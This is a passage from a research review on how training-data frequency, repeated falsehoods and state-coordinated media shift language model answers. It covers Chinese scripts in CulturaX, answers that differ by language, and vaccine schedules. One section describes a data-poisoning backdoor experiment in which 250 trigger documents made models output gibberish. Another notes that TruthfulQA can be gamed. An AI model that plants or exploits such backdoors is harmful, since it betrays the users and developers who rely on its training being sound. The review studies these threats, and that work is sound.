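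Model size alone explained 42.1% of the variance in recall scores, and topic frequency explained a further 17.8%, for a total of about 60%. Within single model families, size and frequency together explained 74–94%, though some of these fits used only three models. Of the 38 models, 37 recalled common topics better than less common ones.

Of the nine references that the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave for political science, eight were the same famous book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. When a small model could not recall what it needed, it gave something common instead. Larger models could recall more obscure work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the best scores of all, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout,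 a topic with 32 works in the catalogue.

This study is correlational, and OpenAlex counts are an indirect measure of what is in a training corpus. It also tested whether models could recall real papers, not whether the papers were right, so a perfect citation of the glyphosate review would have received full marks.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a mathematical prediction about the rarest facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions, even if every birthday in the corpus is correct.

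### Stored facts that a model can't recall

Models often do store rare facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, either alone or followed by a direct question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions (where a band played its first concert, and which band played its first concert at a given venue).

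GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. The gap was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and could recall 84.6% of those. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth and could recall 63.3% of those.

For campaign claims, this suggests that a model can contain a correction without using it. If the carrot myth is common in its training text and the correction is rare, the model may have stored both but still give only the myth in reply to a short question. Calderon and colleagues did not test contradictory claims, so this is an inference. Their results also suggest that reasoning before answering could be a partial remedy. When they wrote out intermediate reasoning, models designed to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they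 had stored but could not recall directly. In Gemini 3 Pro, recall improved more for rare facts than for popular ones.

A user can also put the correction in the prompt, but the model may still answer from memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested the reverse case, where the prompt contains a false statement and the model has memorised the true one. They told 31 models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models generally relied more on memory. Seventeen of the 31 gave the memorised answer more often for countries whose names are common in text. A frequent claim may therefore be harder to correct as well as easier to recall.

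That pattern disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. These models trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the researchers suggest that this may be enough text to learn even rarely mentioned countries well. Another possibility is that the researchers' word counts, taken from a general collection of text, did not match the models' training data. The prompt's wording mattered more than model size or frequency. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital in a plain question-and-answer format, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. Frequency alone was not enough to predict whether a particular correction would work.

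### Training a model on false claims

These studies mostly measured how well models learn true facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) examined whether repeated falsehoods can replace facts that a model already knows. They used continued pretraining (further training on raw text) on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The text covered 52 well-established facts, each paired with a plausible false alternative, such as tiger instead of cheetah for the fastest animal. It imitated news reports, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic writing. They varied the share of the text that gave the false version.

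| False share of the training text | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results reach that level only at 90% and above. Many of the remaining answers matched neither version. When the text was evenly divided between the two versions, less than half of the answers matched the false one, presumably because the original pretraining still favoured the true one. Answers often stayed stable for a long stretch and then switched quickly.

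Answers about concrete, common facts changed most, although one might expect these to be the most stable. Answers about specialised facts and those tied to a particular time changed less. One of the most affected questions was what rubber object hockey players hit back and forth. The correct answer was "puck" and the false one was "ball", but some of the training passages described street hockey, which is played with a ball. There were only 52 facts, so a few questions like this could account for much of the pattern.

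The experiment shows that plain repetition can overwrite known facts. Like Slocum and colleagues' experiment with invented documents, it gives little indication of how much false text would be needed in practice. The training text contained only these 52 claims and their false alternatives, while a web corpus would also contain text that supports the truth indirectly.

### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

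*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others, reports a much smaller number. The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which they pretrained from scratch.

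One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 made models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

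The trigger appears only in the 250 poisoned documents and is always followed by gibberish, so the frequency the model has to match is 250 out of 250, however much other text it reads. For a claim about the world, the frequency also depends on everything else written on the subject, so the result doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a model believe any claim. If *A* passages assert a claim and *D* passages deny it in similar contexts, the share that assert it is *A*/(*A* + *D*). Against 10,000 denials, 250 assertions make up 2.4%, and a campaign would need 10,000 assertions to match the denials. If the corpus grew twentyfold with the same mix, the campaign would need 200,000.

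Anthropic's account limits the result to simple backdoors "designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The formula does suggest a worrying exception for claims that almost nobody else has written about, where *D* is close to zero and a few hundred documents could form a large majority. The claim that AIDS came from Fort Detrick was probably in this position in 1983, before anyone had a reason to deny it. The 250-document experiments did not test claims of this kind.

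The experiment with rival companies by Graf and colleagues shows roughly how much weaker the effect is when text promotes an opinion. In a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, passages that made up 0.001% of the training tokens raised the model's preference for the promoted company from 52.5% to 63.7%. Based on the training sizes in the paper, those passages contained about 520,000 tokens. The 250 backdoor documents reliably produced gibberish with a similar amount of text, about 420,000 tokens. The companies were also an easy case, because the model had almost no preference between them without the added passages.

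With 100 times as much promotional text, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after post-training, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14%. When the passages had no question-and-answer labels, and so looked more like normal web text, no measurable shift remained in the larger model. This is reassuring, but the models were much smaller than commercial ones and the post-training was simple.

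### What copies and paraphrases add

Propaganda campaigns leave both exact copies and paraphrases of their text. Exact copies mainly teach a model to recite it. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises research that consistently shows that repetition makes models more likely to reproduce a text word for word, and that larger models do so after fewer repetitions.

A model that can recite a sentence can't always use the fact in it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared models trained repeatedly on one sentence with models trained on varied examples of the same fact. When the models had to apply the fact or combine it with another, those trained on the repeated sentence scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, because their answers were often only roughly right. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points.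 These examples included question-and-answer pairs and implications as well as paraphrases, so rewording alone may not fully explain the smaller gap.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that exact copies improved performance for about 20 exposures, after which it levelled off and then fell sharply. Paraphrases kept helping up to about 40, but only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and they slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. The benefit also depended on the batch size, the number of text samples a model processes between adjustments to its weights. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. One with batches of 2,048 found that paraphrases made factual learning worse, while another with batches of 96 found that they improved it. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which trained finished models on new facts, most of the gain came from the first three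 paraphrases.

Developers remove duplicates because too much repetition makes a model worse overall. But *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that corpora still contain near-copies, paraphrased templates and pages that say the same thing in other words. Deduplication therefore leaves many copies that teach a large model more than the removed ones would have.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages as additional training text. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this kind of rewriting removed artificial-looking poison, such as strings meant to trigger gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Rewriting can therefore produce new paraphrases of a propaganda campaign's claims long after the campaign has ended.

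## Why training removes scattered errors but keeps consistent ones

Frequency matching explains why a model repeats popular mistakes, but models also answer many questions correctly when much of the text on the subject is wrong. This is partly because people who are wrong often disagree with one another. Suppose that 100 web pages explain how British night fighters found enemy bombers in the dark (the numbers are made up). Forty pages correctly credit radar, and the other 60 give 12 wrong explanations, with five pages for each. A model that copies these proportions gives radar a probability of 40% and each wrong explanation 5%. If it always picks the most probable answer, it will answer radar. But if a ministry persuades all 60 mistaken writers to credit carrots, carrots will have a probability of 60%, and the model will give that answer every time.

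The 12 wrong explanations are scattered errors. A coherent error follows one rule or story, so everyone who makes it gives the same answer. Propaganda campaigns tend to produce coherent errors because their sponsors want everyone to repeat the same thing.

### Testing for a preference for the truth

In the radar example, the right answer ranks first even though the model has no preference for it. Konstantin Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* tests whether training adds such a preference. A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and calculus. Each problem appeared in the training corpus twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one.

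In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contained a random error, such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11 (the correct result is 2*x* + 15). In another, all the wrong solutions to each type of problem came from a single false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which fails to multiply *c* by *a*. Krestnikov then trained small models, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, from scratch.

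To measure a model's preference, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program could have written for a problem, 12 on average for the random slips, and calculated:

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false)]

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to a complete solution, and the sum covers all the wrong solutions on the list. The corpus contains the correct solution and one of the wrong ones once each, so the null value is 50%, the score of a model that only matches frequencies.

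Against random slips, the 86-million-parameter model gave correct solutions a share of 59.0%, and 59.4% on a second corpus built differently. The preference is therefore real but modest. Krestnikov also compared each correct solution only with the wrong one in the corpus, and the correct one scored higher in 87.4% of pairs. This simpler measure exaggerates the preference, because a model that can't remember which slip it saw spreads its probability over many possible slips, so each one gets little.

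The smaller models did not prefer correct answers on the main corpus, giving them shares of 18.6% to 44.1%. Part of this shortfall comes from the measure, since in a related test the smallest model gave correct answers a share of only 64.1% even after training on a corpus with no errors.

Overall, no model preferred correct solutions to wrong ones that followed the coherent false rules. The share of cases in which the correct solution was preferred ranged from 43.5% in the smallest model to 48.8% in the largest. These shares fell slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%.

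How often a coherent error appears in the training data therefore determines whether the model favors it. When a false rule supplied 60% of the solutions in the second type of corpus, the smallest model rated the false solution higher in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. Random errors had much less effect. With four of them for every correct solution, a model that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

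The difference also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions, which is closer to what a user would see. The largest of these models solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors, but only 35.5% after training on coherent errors.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A falsehood doesn't have to be the same every time to survive training. In another experiment, Krestnikov made the wrong answers by adding one of ten fixed numbers to the correct product. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which of the ten to add, so a model could learn the pattern. Harder versions used the last digits of two or three numbers. In the hardest version, the choice depended on the sum of all the numbers, and no model learned the pattern. The results below are for a model with 474 million parameters on problems it had not seen in training.

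| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The model's preference for the correct answer weakened when it could predict which error would appear. The same difference between random errors and the easiest error pattern appeared in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

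The models still gave the correct answer nearly twice the probability of the wrong answer that matched the pattern. The share fell below 50% because the models also gave some probability to other wrong answers, and they may have been less sure of their arithmetic. Krestnikov could not separate these explanations because the saved results contained only ratios of probabilities.

### The cause is still unknown

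The experiments started from the hypothesis that training favours whatever is easier to compress. A model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits, and one false rule takes much less space than thousands of unrelated errors. If compression were the cause, training should favour the truth more strongly when the false system is more complicated.

Two tests of this prediction failed. One used a corpus in which each wrong solution followed a rule picked at random from a set of false rules. As the set grew from one rule to ten, the percentage of pairs in which the correct solution scored higher rose from 47% to 90%, but the correct solution's share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. An earlier version of the paper used the rise in pairs won as its main evidence for compression, but Krestnikov has withdrawn that argument. The other test used a single false rule that required the model to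 remember 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so its share did not rise as the false rule became more complicated.

Consistency does not always protect an error. The simplest rule in that second test was perfectly consistent, yet the correct solution's share stayed above 50% in models of every size, from 55.6% in the largest to 63.0% in the second smallest. The rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. The false multiplication may have conflicted with correct ones elsewhere in the corpus, but nobody has tested this.

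All these models were far smaller than commercial ones, and most of their training text was artificial mathematics. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

### From false algebra to false history

A propaganda campaign resembles a coherent error in the most important respect because it repeats one story, sometimes in fixed phrases, as China's scripted news does. It can also resemble errors that follow a pattern. If a government blames every shortage on saboteurs and every epidemic on a foreign laboratory, its false explanations differ, but a model could learn which one goes with which kind of event.

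Some evidence comes from ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained models on a mixture of original Wikipedia paragraphs and altered ones in which, for example, "Japan" always replaced "France" and "Tokyo" always replaced "Paris". The models rated the original paragraph higher in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not favor it. Pham and colleagues trained existing models on contradictory biographies and found that the two versions of a fact ended up with similar probabilities, such as 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL. When they reworded the prompts, GPT-2 XL gave both versions for 48% of the facts, and three newer models did so for more than 65%. A model can therefore learn both versions of a fact and give either one, depending on how the question is worded.

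The main objection to this comparison is that a false claim about history must also fit the rest of the corpus, while a false rule in the mathematical corpora affected only its own type of problem. The Fort Detrick story conflicts with a large body of text about related viruses in African primates, much of which was not written to rebut the KGB. A model that learns from this text may give the story a lower probability than its frequency alone would suggest.

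One of Krestnikov's smaller experiments supports this objection. When the corpus linked problems with coherent errors to checks from other areas of mathematics, the correct solution scored higher in 70.9% of pairs for the smallest model and 60.5% for the largest. Without the checks, the figures were 47.2% and 51.4%. This comparison did not use the share measure, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. In a separate corpus, the false rules contradicted one another (addition gave one too many and subtraction two too few), but the correct solution scored higher in only 49.0% of pairs. A contradiction seems to help only if some text brings the conflicting claims together.

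Slocum and colleagues saw something similar in a much larger model. After training on documents that described a false law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when they asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the error. The model still had the conflicting knowledge but used it only when the task called for it.

This probably protects models better against some campaigns than others. The Fort Detrick story has consequences for virology, which means many documents bear on it. The carrot claim has very few consequences, because hardly any other page on the web would need to change if extra carrots did help well-fed people see in the dark.

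### Slogans and popular myths

Before these experiments, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) had studied coherent errors in real web text. Their paper, *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common false belief. They called a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if the answer had a high probability in the training text. One hundred of the questions concern general misconceptions, such as the idea that a goldfish has a three-second memory.

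Other questions concern advertising. One asks which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering models' answers, notes that models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data. Another asks what the ultimate driving machine is, and the preferred answer is that people would disagree. A slogan is a clear example of a consistent error, because the company pays to get people repeating the same words and few people publish a correction. However, nobody has traced these answers to specific documents.

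The best model in 2021, a version of GPT-3 with instructions to avoid common myths, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model scored 17 percentage points below a model one-sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

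As the mirror example suggests, the small models did well partly by giving uninformative answers, because the test counts "I have no comment" as truthful. When only answers that are both true and informative count, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 14.2% and the largest 18.2%. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't give evasive answers, so evasiveness doesn't explain the whole trend.

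To check whether the form of the questions caused the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each. GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies came from China but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies came from the United States. Larger models did better on the altered questions. This is good evidence that popular false answers caused the errors. The scores do not measure how often GPT-3 was wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers had dropped questions that it consistently answered correctly.

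The trend soon reversed. The largest versions of models again improved with size when they were trained on human preferences, given access to web search or trained on more carefully filtered data. Larger versions of an Anthropic model did better only after training to answer as if prompted to be helpful and honest, which suggests that size alone was not enough.

Later scores are higher but hard to compare. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered truthfully 70% of the time, as judged by another model. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used its own automatic scoring and gave DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 67% for accuracy. DeepSeek-V3's overall score was 0.74 on logical falsehoods but only 0.30 in the "Misinformation" category. Today's leading models are much stronger than any of these.

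A high score on this test may also overstate how truthful a model is. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree, made of a few rules about the wording of the answers, could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The test's creators released a new version in response. The questions have also been public since 2021, so later models may have learned the answers from their training data.

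### Truthful and untruthful authors

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that when a model has learned both a myth and its correction, which one it gives depends on what kind of author seems to be writing. According to this hypothesis, reliable authors tend to share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can learn to recognise this group, which the paper calls a truthful persona, and continue a text as one of its members would. It can do the same with unreliable authors.

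Researchers tested the idea on Alpaca, an early assistant model. They could predict whether its answer to a question would be truthful, with up to about 70% accuracy, from its internal activity while it processed the question. They also trained it on true answers to most of the *TruthfulQA* questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers instead reduced it to 10%. Human graders found a smaller rise after training on true answers, from 32% to 58%.

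The result is less convincing on a separate set of misconceptions, where truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer in the original test, so Alpaca may partly have learned a habit of answering "no".

Their experiment with artificial arithmetic is cleaner. Each equation carried its author's name, and each operation had a true and a false meaning. When the training data included a group of authors who were nearly always right, a small model answered correctly when imitating a reliable author on an operation it had never seen that author use. A model trained on data in which different authors were right about different operations gave wrong answers even when imitating the most reliable author. The first model had still kept the consistent error and associated it with certain authors. Its internal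 activity contained both the true and the false answer, whichever author it was imitating.

This may explain why models can do better on real text than in Krestnikov's experiments, where nothing in the style of a solution showed whether its author was reliable.

If the same hypothesis holds, a model should tend to group propaganda in official prose with reliable text, because a news agency report, a state-approved textbook or a ghostwritten journal article has the style of a reliable author. The model should then be more likely to treat the KGB's story as true after training on an article in the style of a science reporter than after training on a pamphlet full of spelling mistakes that makes the same claim.

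Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested the effect of style directly, though not with propaganda. They invented 1,000 people and trained models on two contradictory biographies of each, in different styles. Llama 2 7B favoured facts in newspaper style over those in social media style 60.7% of the time, and over those in novel style 63.9% of the time. It favoured correct spelling over poor spelling 59.5% of the time. The preference for newspaper style was stronger in larger models and reached 77.3% in one with 6.9 billion parameters. For most models, then, a moderate difference in frequency could probably outweigh the advantage of official style.

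Li and colleagues also tested where such preferences come from by attributing statements to made-up newspapers and having one group agree with most of the other training text. The model then favoured that group on new facts that had no other evidence. When both groups had equal support, it showed almost no preference. A source therefore gained credibility by agreeing with most of the training text, whether or not that text was right.

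A state newspaper can easily meet that standard. Most of what it prints about football results, the weather and foreign elections agrees with other sources, so a model may come to treat its political claims as credible too. Censorship would strengthen this effect by removing text that contradicts those claims. On subjects where a corpus contains plenty of uncensored reporting that contradicts the newspaper, a model could instead learn to discount text written in its style. The same official prose could therefore influence a model trained mainly on one country's domestic web much more than a model trained on a wider range of sources.

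## State media in training corpora and its effect on model answers

Researchers have studied the influence of official text on language models most thoroughly in the case of China. Software can recognise the wording of the scripts that the government gives newspapers wherever it appears. Written Chinese also shares few tokens with English, so a model's answers in the two languages depend on partly different text.

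### Two Chinese encyclopedias

An early test used online encyclopedias. China has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015, which by one estimate cut the site's traffic by about 3 million page views a day. An earlier block, in 2005, also reduced contributions from people who weren't blocked, because they had fewer readers. By 2019 the domestic alternative, Baidu Baike, had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, which made it attractive as training data. But its staff review edits before publication, and its rules accept only government media as sources on sensitive subjects such as national leaders. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) describes an attempt by the researchers to create an entry called "June Fourth Movement", after the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which produced an automatic error message.

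Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings from the two encyclopedias. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, computed so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. The researchers measured, for example, whether "democracy" was closer to words for stability or to words for chaos. The two sets of embeddings differed significantly on democracy, freedom, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history. These differences also affected programs that rated how positive headlines were. Programs trained on the same headlines but with different embeddings gave different ratings to headlines that mentioned elections or the Communist Party.

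Word embeddings are much simpler than today's models. The two encyclopedias also have different writers, so censorship may not explain the whole gap. Still, the study showed that a developer could bring a government's influence into a model just by choosing the larger of two encyclopedias.

### Finding government scripts in a corpus

In six studies, Waight and colleagues, including Yang and Roberts, followed state-coordinated media (news that a government has scripted or selected) from newspapers to model answers. They started with two collections of Chinese text. The first had 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The second had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and shows users approved news.

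They then looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl, with about 189 million documents in Chinese. A program listed every sequence of five consecutive words in each document and calculated the cosine similarity between documents, which is 0 if they share no sequences and 1 if their sequences are identical. Waight and colleagues counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 100 different sequences each would reach 0.2 if they shared 20 of them, since 20/√(100 × 100) = 0.2. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 85.6% of them and the other in 94.8%.

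More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, matched the state-coordinated collections. This is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison is a little unfair because it counts state-coordinated text copied anywhere on the web, but Wikipedia text only on its own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the state-coordinated collections still had about 12 times as many matches.

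The share was much higher among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, where between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the term. Documents about football or the weather were close to the overall rate of 1.64%. The higher figures probably matter more for a model's answers, because documents about football have little effect on what a model learns about the Party's Central Committee.

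Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matches shared only some passages with the official text. Waight and colleagues think that crawlers copied some newspapers that had to print the scripts, but that more of the text probably got into the corpus because standard official phrasing had spread across the Chinese internet. For example, a company adds to the total when it pastes a Party slogan into its own announcement, even if nobody ordered it to do so.

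The 1.64% figure is an imperfect measure of state influence. Waight and colleagues consider it too low because it leaves out most indirect effects, including everything that censorship kept off the web. But a match shows only shared wording, so a foreign newspaper that quotes a script to criticise it could also match.

### Official phrases in commercial models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training corpora, so researchers looked for signs of memorisation. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the model supplied roughly the right ending.

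The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. One memorised phrase was an instruction to be guided by Xi Jinping's thought and to "enhance the Four Consciousnesses". Many of the ordinary phrases were legal notices, such as disclaimers that an article represents only its author's views.

The official phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary ones, judging by how many different endings each opening had in a sample of web text. About 44% of the ordinary phrases had only one ending, compared with 6.5% of the official ones. The models' ability to complete the official phrases is therefore good evidence that they had trained on official wording. It doesn't show how much of it they had seen, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise.

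### Training a model on scripted news

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used continued pretraining on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three collections:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- articles from state-controlled newspapers that it had not scripted, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
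- general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without detectable state-coordinated text

Each copy then received the same short post-training in English so that it could answer questions. According to the project's web page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, the baseline was a Llama 2 model with this post-training and no additional pretraining. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and picked the answer in each pair that was more favourable to China. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

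After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other collections also shifted answers in China's favour, but less strongly. Some of the shift therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, so the comparison with unscripted news is a better measure of the scripts' effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the baseline model and the model trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered that it was. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country. The one trained on unscripted news answered that China was not autocratic, but described a hybrid system.

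A score of 80% measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. When asked whether local elections in China were fair, the baseline model already answered that they were fair "to a certain extent". All three trained models dropped that qualification, although the one trained on unscripted news went on to list serious problems. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

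The effect spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text, and weaker in Korean. Results were similar for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. But the effect shrank when the post-training was in Chinese instead of English. Companies that sell assistants to Chinese speakers presumably include Chinese in their post-training, so the main experiment may overstate the effect in those assistants.

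A bigger problem with applying the 80% figure to commercial models is the share of scripted news in the experiment. It made up all of the additional text given to one copy of the model, while matching documents make up 1.64% of Chinese CulturaX and at most about a quarter of its documents on any political term tested. That copy also read the scripts last, and text from late in training tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, which seems right.

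### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from this text, they should be more favourable to China when they answer in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers to hide their original language. Nine research assistants judged which answer in each pair was more favourable. They chose the one originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries.

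A larger comparison used language models as judges. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The more capable model from each company showed the larger gap. Questions about the United Kingdom or the United States showed no clear pattern, but several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This may be because Chinese state media cover those governments favourably, although the experiment did not test that.

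The result for other countries was nearly even because some questions got clearly more favourable answers in Chinese, others got clearly less favourable ones, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. Changing the language therefore also changes answers about other countries, but China is distinctive in that most of the changes go in the same direction.

The team also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company subject to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. Direct control of a developer can evidently shift a model's answers much further than anything GPT-4o picked up from the web.

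The researchers used WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, to check that ordinary users would see the effect. They estimated that 1.7% of its Chinese-language conversations began with a question or request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. The researchers then gave the commercial models 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models were again more favourable in Chinese. The large number of writing requests is a little worrying, because some of that writing will probably end up on web pages that later models train on.

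### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Poland and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. A government's influence over the press should be easiest to see there, since few people elsewhere write in the language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, once in English and once in the national language. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

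In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable. The pattern was weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially for the Claude models, whose answers often avoided judging them.

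General differences in tone, such as some languages being more respectful or models writing blander answers in languages they know less well, are unlikely to explain the result. When Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in the same languages, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared. They also replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language and tried other measures of media freedom, with similar results in nearly every case.

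Other explanations are harder to exclude. People may write favourably about their government because they like it. Developers may also train their models more carefully on political questions in English than in a language such as Tajik. Only six of the 37 countries fall into the worst category for press freedom, and they differ from countries such as Norway and Denmark in many ways besides press freedom. Waight and colleagues concede that each study has other possible explanations, some benign, but argue that state influence best fits all six studies. The argument is persuasive for China, because the text, the memorised phrases and the training experiment all support it. The only evidence for the other countries is the correlation, and nobody has searched a corpus for their governments' scripts.

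Comparing a model's answers across languages can also miss state media's influence. If state media made the model more favourable to a government in English too, the gap between languages would shrink even though the total effect had grown. A developer could close the gap completely by translating every question into English before the model answers it, but this would not remove state media's influence on the model.

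Most of the main results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, which are now well behind the frontier. Waight and colleagues say they replicated the phrase test, the Chinese and English comparison and the 37-country comparison on the newest models available at publication. They also provide a website where readers can explore the data for current models. The continued pretraining has not been replicated on a leading commercial model, because only the companies that make those models could do it.

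### Vaccine schedules

The same process should work for any institution that publishes large amounts of consistent text, including one with good motives. Waight and colleagues tested this with childhood vaccine schedules from 59 countries, covering 1,128 doses in total. They asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age in months a child should receive each dose.

In every language, GPT-4o most often answered with the American schedule. It did so 68.8% of the time overall, partly because many countries recommend the same ages. For the 487 doses where the national schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o was more likely to give the correct national age when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in the country. The researchers estimated that it would do so 8% of the time if 60% of the speakers lived there, and 16.8% of the time if 98% did.

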